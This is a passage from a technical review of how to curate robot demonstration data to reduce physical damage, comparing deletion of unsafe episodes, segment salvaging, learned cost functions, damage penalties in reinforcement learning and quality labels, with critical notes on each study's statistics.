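Balaji and colleagues say they ran each task 30 times, but every percentage they report is a multiple of four, which fits 25 runs better. If so, GR00T opened the microwave door in 23 of the 25 runs, one of them safely. Some of the handling counted as unsafe might not damage a real microwave, because DamageSim's thresholds are approximate.

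In *SafeManip*, Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using rules about the order of events. They tested six policies, including three variants with different training, on 50 simulated household tasks. They found that training changes that raised task success did not reliably reduce violations of these rules.

Fan and colleagues also showed that successful runs contain safety information that a success label doesn't record. They built 607 pairs of simulated runs from the same starting positions, in which both runs succeeded but only one was safe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. The share of test runs without a safety violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

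### Are smoother and more consistent demonstrations gentler?

Skill and gentleness are likely to overlap somewhat. An operator who keeps overshooting and correcting has more chances to hit something. Unreliable strategies can also be rough, and Chen and colleagues give the example of dropping a spoon into its holder from above. Deleting both kinds of demonstration would raise success and probably reduce impacts too.

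The data from Fan and colleagues partly support this view. In 18,000 simulated runs, 58% of failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of successes. These figures imply that about 28% of all runs were unsafe, so keeping only the successes would have reduced the unsafe share to 22%. That is the opposite of the invented example at the start of this section. The improvement is modest, though, and about two-thirds of the unsafe runs were successes, so they would have been kept. The runs came from trained policies, and human demonstrations might show a different pattern.

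Within the same set of tasks, policies with higher success rates tended to be somewhat safer. The rank correlation was 0.34, so the more successful policy was also the safer one in about two-thirds of pairs, compared with half if success and safety were unrelated.

Consistency looks less promising as a guide. In the book task, Agia and colleagues also tried DemInf, a method that gives higher scores to varied demonstrations whose actions are predictable from the situation. It scored the horizontal pulls higher because they varied less, but those pulls taught the policy to drop the second book, and success barely improved. In the bin task, it scored the lifting demonstrations lower because they varied more, and the resulting policy kept sliding the bin. Neither task was about damage, but in both the more consistent movement was the wrong one to copy. An operator who handles each fragile object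 differently depending on where it stands may also look inconsistent.

Researchers could test the link between smoothness and damage without training a policy by scoring recorded demonstrations with DamageSim. They could rank the same recordings by duration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and consistency, delete the worst half under each ranking, and count the damaging episodes that remain. None of the studies described here reports this comparison.

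## Should damaging episodes be deleted or kept and labelled?

Selecting demonstrations for task success leaves many damaging ones in the data, so developers who want to deal with damage need to label it separately. They could then delete the damaging episodes, keep only the harmless parts, use the episodes to train a model that recognises risky actions, or leave them in the training set labelled as bad.

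### What deletion costs

Robot data is expensive to collect, and strict filters discard most of it. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of SayCan, whose developers recorded 276,000 episodes and kept 12,000 successful ones, or about 4%. Much of the discarded material may have been good, since an arm that fails to open a cabinet may still have gripped the handle correctly.

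A more technical objection is that deletion can make small errors more serious. When a policy drifts off the demonstrators' route, it reaches situations that nobody recorded, makes larger errors there and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell put a limit on this effect in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy $\hat{\pi}$ departs from the expert's action with an average probability of at most $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. Then its expected total cost $J$ satisfies

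$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The square appears because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the chance of a first mistake at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, and in the worst case all $T-t+1$ steps from then on cost 1, the extra cost adds up to $\epsilon\,T(T+1)/2$, which is never more than $T^2\epsilon$.

In a 200-step task with an error rate of 0.1% per step, a policy would spend about 20 steps off course in the worst case, but only about one if it always recovered within five steps. Examples of recovery are therefore valuable, and a filter that removes every episode with a dangerous moment will remove some of them.

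A robot can return to its route after knocking over a wineglass, but the glass stays broken, so the useful recovery examples are those in which the operator corrects the movement before contact. Most damaging episodes don't contain such a correction, so the need for recovery data is a better reason to record more near misses than to keep accidents.

### Steering the demonstrator towards danger

Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, record near misses deliberately. While an expert controls the robot, a program adds a disturbance $d$ to each command, so the robot carries out

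$$\pi^G(x) = \pi^*(x) + d(x)$$

in state $x$. The dataset stores only the expert's own command $\pi^*(x)$. If the program pushes a drone towards a post and the pilot steers away, the policy learns to steer away.

To choose the disturbance, the program first calculates how close the robot would come to an obstacle under the best possible avoidance controls and the worst possible disturbance. It then applies the push that reduces this distance fastest. The maximum strength varies randomly from step to step, so the expert has to correct both mild and severe pushes.

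In a simulated test with a wheeled robot, stronger pushes towards obstacles made the learned policy safer. It collided in 19% of runs when the pushes could reach 20% of the steering range, and in 7% when they could reach 60%. Its collision-free routes became about 6% worse by the expert's own measure. Random pushes did not improve safety, so the benefit came from the direction of the pushes, not from added variety in the data.

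Ciftci and colleagues also tested the method on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone. A human pilot used a game controller to record five demonstrations on two obstacle layouts. The researchers then flew each policy five times on each of four layouts.

| Obstacles in the first and second row | In the training data | Collisions, ordinary cloning | Collisions, SAFE-GIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Yes | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
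| 2 and 2 | Yes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 and 3 | No | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 and 2, closer together | No | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Overall, the ordinary policy collided in 11 of 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL policy in none. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, although with only 20 flights, the SAFE-GIL policy's true collision rate could still be about 14%. The result also shows that collision-free demonstrations can still teach an unsafe policy, because they contain too little information about what to do near an obstacle.

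Applying this to household manipulation would be harder. The method requires a model of how the robot moves and a definition of failure, and the operator has to be able to correct the pushes. Ciftci and colleagues warn that a disturbance can become too strong for the expert to recover from. With a robot arm near real glasses, some demonstrations would end with broken glass. Collecting the demonstrations in a simulator would be safer, and a damage filter could then delete the attempts in which the operator failed to recover.

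The earlier precaution of deleting near misses as well as collisions conflicts with SAFE-GIL's approach, because a filter based only on distance would delete the recoveries that SAFE-GIL is designed to collect. A better rule might be to keep the episode if, when the hand was closest to the bottle, the operator was commanding it to move away.

The later TAIL-Safe system (2026), described earlier, collects its examples of failure in a simulator, without endangering people or equipment. But its monitor has to keep running on the robot, while SAFE-GIL puts the corrections into the policy.

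### Salvaging the good parts of failed episodes

Wu and colleagues try to recover the useful segments of failed episodes by looking for segments that resemble successful ones. Their method, SSDF, first trains a network on all the recordings to fill in hidden images, robot readings and actions. The network learns to summarise what is happening in a short segment $\tau$ as three lists of numbers, $z^o$, $z^m$ and $z^a$, one for each kind of data. The segment's raw score depends on its distance from the most similar segment $\tau'$ in the successful demonstrations:

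$$w(\tau) = \max_{\tau'} \Big( -\sum_{j \in \{o,m,a\}} \big\| z^j(\tau) - z^j(\tau') \big\| \Big)$$

SSDF rescales these scores to range from 0 to 1. It keeps failed segments that score above 0.9 and adds them to the successful demonstrations at a reduced weight.

The researchers tested this on a real Franka arm with five tasks, such as opening a drawer and stacking blocks. Each task had 30 successful and 70 failed demonstrations. The policy trained with the salvaged segments succeeded in 45% of trials on average, compared with 39% for the same kind of policy trained only on successes. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of five, which suggests 20 trials per task. If so, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

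In a simulated block-stacking test, Wu and colleagues examined the risk of keeping failed data by varying the minimum score for a failed segment and measuring the resulting policy's success rate.

| Minimum score | Failed samples kept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180,000 | 17.2% |
| 0.50 | 57,000 | 21.6% |
| 0.80 | 16,000 | 66.4% |
| 0.90 | 8,800 | 88.0% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 83.6% |

A similar network trained only on successful demonstrations reached 81.6%. The best cut-off, which discarded 95% of the failed data, raised this by about six percentage points, while keeping all the data lowered it by 64 points. On these numbers, deleting every failed episode is the safer choice for a curator who can't tune the cut-off by testing many policies.

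Wu and colleagues measured success, not damage, but their method could be adapted by using clean episodes as the good examples and taking the segments from damaging ones. It might then catch an early decision that leads to damage seconds later, which timestep filtering can miss. If no clean episode steers left towards the wineglass, the segment where the operator turns left would get a low score, even though nothing has broken yet. But an unusual but good recovery would also get a low score, because nothing in the clean episodes resembles it.

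In their 2025 poster, Sojib and colleagues divide demonstrations by non-experts into subtasks, learn what each subtask normally looks like, and remove the subtasks furthest from normal. Their measure of distance accounts for how much each feature usually varies. This method can also remove behaviour that is rare but careful.

### Using unsafe recordings to learn what to avoid

Damaging episodes show what damage looks like, and deleting them discards that information. Several methods start with a small set of recordings known to be unsafe and a larger, unsorted set. They assume that most recordings in both sets show the task being completed.

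#### Subtracting unsafe behaviour

An early example comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023). Let $d^U$, $d^P$ and $d^N$ describe how often each combination of situation and action occurs in the unsorted, safe and unsafe recordings. If a share $\alpha$ of the unsorted data is unsafe, then

$$d^U = (1-\alpha)\,d^P + \alpha\,d^N \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^P = \frac{d^U - \alpha\,d^N}{1-\alpha}$$

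In the earlier shelf example, six operators steered right and four steered left into the wineglass. The unsorted data is therefore 60% right turns and 40% left turns, while the unsafe examples are all left turns. Subtracting 0.4 of the unsafe behaviour leaves only right turns, without anyone labelling the ten recordings.

In practice, nobody knows $\alpha$. Jang and colleagues use the largest value that never makes the result negative. This works perfectly if safe operators never do what unsafe operators do. Suppose, however, that one of the six safe operators also steered left but lifted the box over the glass. The method would then set $\alpha$ to 0.5 instead of 0.4 and remove every left turn, including the safe one. It puts a sixth of the safe behaviour in the wrong place. (The formula Jang and colleagues give for the largest possible error would allow only a seventh, apparently because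 of a sign error in the proof.)

On five simulated control tasks, SafeDICE produced fewer safety violations on average than the competing methods. On one task, balancing a pole on a cart, it did not clearly reduce violations in the worst runs, because some starting positions made a violation unavoidable.

#### Learning a cost from groups of recordings

SafeMIL, which Burnwal and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, instead trains a network $\hat{c}$ to score each action in each situation from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less safe actions. Many unsorted recordings are unsafe too, so a simple training rule that required every known unsafe recording to score higher than every unsorted one would get many comparisons wrong.

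SafeMIL compares groups instead. It draws $K$ known unsafe recordings and $K$ unsorted ones, and gives each group $B$ the score

$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\hat{c}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\gamma$ makes later moments count slightly less. Training raises the score of the unsafe group relative to the unsorted one. If a share $p$ of the unsorted recordings is safe, the unsorted group contains at least one safe recording with probability

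$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If only 10% of recordings are safe, a random group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one safe recording, and a group of 64 has a 99.9% chance. In a simulated swimming task, larger groups produced safer policies, until the improvement levelled off.

SafeMIL trains a policy to imitate the unsorted recordings, giving less weight to those it estimates to be less safe. The researchers tested it on six simulated tasks, using 50 unsafe recordings and 200 unsorted ones. It was the safest method on the three tasks with speed limits and on one of the three navigation tasks. On another navigation task, an older method that ranks recordings was safer.

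#### Adding a cost to the training objective

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, also learn a cost from unsafe examples, but use it to change the policy's training. They estimate the total future cost $Q_c$ of an action and add it to the cloning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and $s_0$ is a starting situation. The first term rewards the policy for copying every unsorted recording, including the damaging ones. The second term pushes it towards actions with a lower predicted cost. The penalty becomes stronger when the policy chooses actions with a higher predicted cost than those in the recordings.

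OSIL handles data in which recordings range from almost safe to very unsafe, while SafeDICE assumes two distinct groups. On six simulated tasks with such a range, SafeDICE was usually no safer than cloning all the recordings. OSIL was nearly as safe as a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. It became less safe as the number of known unsafe recordings fell from 50 to 5, presumably because the remaining examples covered fewer kinds of danger.

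#### How these methods compare with deletion

None of the three papers includes a test on a physical robot. The tasks involve simulated vehicles, swimmers and walkers, and unsafe behaviour means things like speeding or entering a marked area. Recognising that a gripper is pressing too hard on an egg may require information that isn't in the recording.

The comparisons also leave out the most relevant alternative, which is to use accurate labels to find the safe recordings and clone only those. In Haroon and Fleming's simulated tests, described earlier, that simple approach stayed within the cost budget on far more tasks than three more elaborate methods. Those were not the three methods compared here, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more sophisticated use of unsafe data will work better than deleting it.

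SafeDICE and SafeMIL also come close to deletion. Both end by cloning the unsorted data with lower weights on unsafe behaviour, and they use the known unsafe examples mainly to set those weights. This suggests that curators could compromise by removing damaging episodes from the policy's training set but keeping them to train a detector.

### Damage as a penalty

A robot that learns by trial and error can use damage more directly. In this approach, called reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and learns to get more reward. Balaji and colleagues subtract the damage calculated by DamageSim from the reward for completing the task:

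$$r(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - w\big(d_{\text{mech}}(t) + d_{\text{therm}}(t) + d_{\text{fluid}}(t)\big)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the damage matters compared with the task. They tested this in simulation in three ways.

| Training method | Task | Safe completion without the damage penalty | Safe completion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion steering of a trained policy | Shelve a cereal box | 13% | 33% |
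| Fine-tuning a trained policy | Move a glass of water | 20% | 100% |
| Learning from scratch | Place a plate | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

For the first two tasks, the middle figure is for the cloned policy before any reinforcement learning, so part of the improvement could come from further practice and not from the damage penalty. The plate task is the only one with results for reinforcement learning both with and without the penalty.

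In diffusion steering, a second network learns to choose the random noise that the trained policy turns into movements. The policy itself stays the same, so steering can only select from movements the policy can already produce. If nearly all of them push the box towards the bottles, choosing better noise will help only a little. Fine-tuning can change the policy, which may partly explain its larger improvement, though the tasks also differed.

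The shelving result is also uncertain. If both figures come from 30 runs, as in the imitation experiment, safe completions rose from 4 to 10, which could be due to chance. Balaji and colleagues steered the policy trained without health bars. Starting from the filtered policy might have worked better and would also have tested whether deletion and reinforcement learning complement each other.

With a penalty, the reward for completing a task can also outweigh the damage done. In the shelving task, the robot received 1 point for completing the task, and the researchers scaled damage across all the task objects to between −1 and 0. If that means averaging over the five objects, destroying one wineglass would subtract 0.2, so a robot that shelved the box but broke the glass would still score 0.8, while one that safely gave up would score 0. Developers can avoid this by raising $w$ or by setting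 a limit on damage. Balaji and colleagues give a mathematical version of the second option, in which the policy maximises the task reward subject to a limit on expected damage.

The larger obstacle is that a policy learning by trial and error on a real robot would have to cause some damage before it could learn to avoid it. The steering run took about 520,000 training steps and the fine-tuning run about 30,000, both in a simulator where breaking a glass did no real harm. A real robot would also need sensors to measure the damage, whereas a person can label a recorded episode afterwards.

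### Telling a large model which data is good

Developers of large robot models often keep imperfect data but use it at a different stage of training from their best data. In *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the company Physical Intelligence describes training a model on a large and varied collection of robot data, then fine-tuning it on a smaller set of high-quality demonstrations. The company argues that the model needs both, because it learns to work efficiently from the high-quality demonstrations, but they contain too few mistakes to teach it how to recover from them.

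For its $\pi^*_{0.6}$ model (2025), the company added explicit quality labels. It trains a separate network to predict how far the robot is from successfully finishing, with a large penalty for failure. The advantage $A$ of an action measures how much better things go after it than the network expected. The label is

$$I_t = \begin{cases}\text{positive} & \text{if } A(o_t,a_t) > \epsilon\\ \text{negative} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

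where $\epsilon$ is a cut-off. The policy receives this label as an extra input during training, so it learns from good and bad actions but can tell them apart. When the robot works, the developers always set the label to positive. The training data includes demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who take over when it makes a mistake. The corrections always count as positive.

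Physical Intelligence tested the method on real robots that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. It reported that the method more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. This is better evidence for keeping and labelling imperfect data than the simulated studies provide, but it is about speed and success rather than damage. Shoving a wineglass aside could earn a positive label if it gets a box onto the shelf two seconds sooner. To make the labels useful for safety, developers would also have to penalize damage.

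Even with perfect damage labels, labelling and deletion may produce similar policies. In the simple counting model used earlier, a policy told to act "clean" would reproduce the frequencies in the clean examples alone, as it would after deletion. Any advantage of labelling has to come from a neural network learning things from damaging episodes that also help it act cleanly. For example, those episodes can help it recognise a bottle or learn how a grip looks from the wrist camera.

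That sharing can also cause harm. If only damaging episodes show the box touching the wineglass, the network has no clean example for that situation. When asked for a clean action there, it may produce something close to the action in those episodes, which is to keep pushing. Deleting the episodes wouldn't provide a clean example either, but it would remove the examples of pushing.

### When to delete and when to keep

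Deletion works with any imitation learning method, needs no new network or penalty weight, and lets another team check exactly which episodes the policy was trained on. Training also no longer rewards the policy for copying the damaging act in the deleted episodes, although the policy can still learn that act from an episode the filter missed or produce it by extrapolating from the remaining data.

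The hardware evidence favours deletion when clean demonstrations already cover the task. In the cup-transport study, policies retrained on the good demonstrations almost always succeeded, while the best edits worked nearly as well but left traces of the bad episodes. Deletion is also the more cautious choice when a team has reliable labels for whole episodes but can't test many versions of the policy, because the block-stacking results show that the harm from keeping too much bad data can far exceed the benefit of keeping a little good data.

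The case for keeping segments is strongest when demonstrations are scarce and the accident comes late. If 40 of 60 recordings end with a spill, deleting all 40 leaves only 20 examples of how to pick up the glass. Deleting only the pours from those 40 would keep all 60 pickups. Someone would still have to check that the pickup didn't cause the spill, for instance because the operator gripped the glass at an angle. The evidence from real robots for salvaging segments is weak, so it would be sensible to also train a policy on only the clean episodes for comparison.

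If the robot fails mainly after small deviations, deleting or labelling the old accidents is unlikely to be enough. The quadrotor experiment supports recording new demonstrations in which an expert recovers from a dangerous situation. This takes more work than relabelling an archive, but it shows the robot the correct action there.

A learned cost function makes most sense when a company has thousands of unsorted recordings and a few dozen known accidents. The company should measure the function's errors in detecting damage, because all the published tests were done in simulation. Reinforcement learning with a damage penalty suits teams that have a good simulator, and its benefits depend on how well the simulated damage matches real damage.

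For large pretrained models, strict deletion is easier to justify in the final fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data. The fine-tuning set is small enough to inspect and directly shapes how the robot does the task, while the pretraining data has to cover many unusual situations. The π0.5 results in the cup study fit this approach, because the researchers used the pretrained network as it was and filtered only the cup demonstrations. But they did not test whether harmful habits from pretraining reappear in situations that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover.

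Researchers could compare the two approaches directly on a real robot by adding one policy to the three-way experiment proposed earlier. They would train it on all the demonstrations, with damage labels, and instruct it during the trials to behave as in the clean episodes. If it broke fewer things than the policy trained only on clean episodes, that would be good evidence for keeping and labelling the damaging ones.
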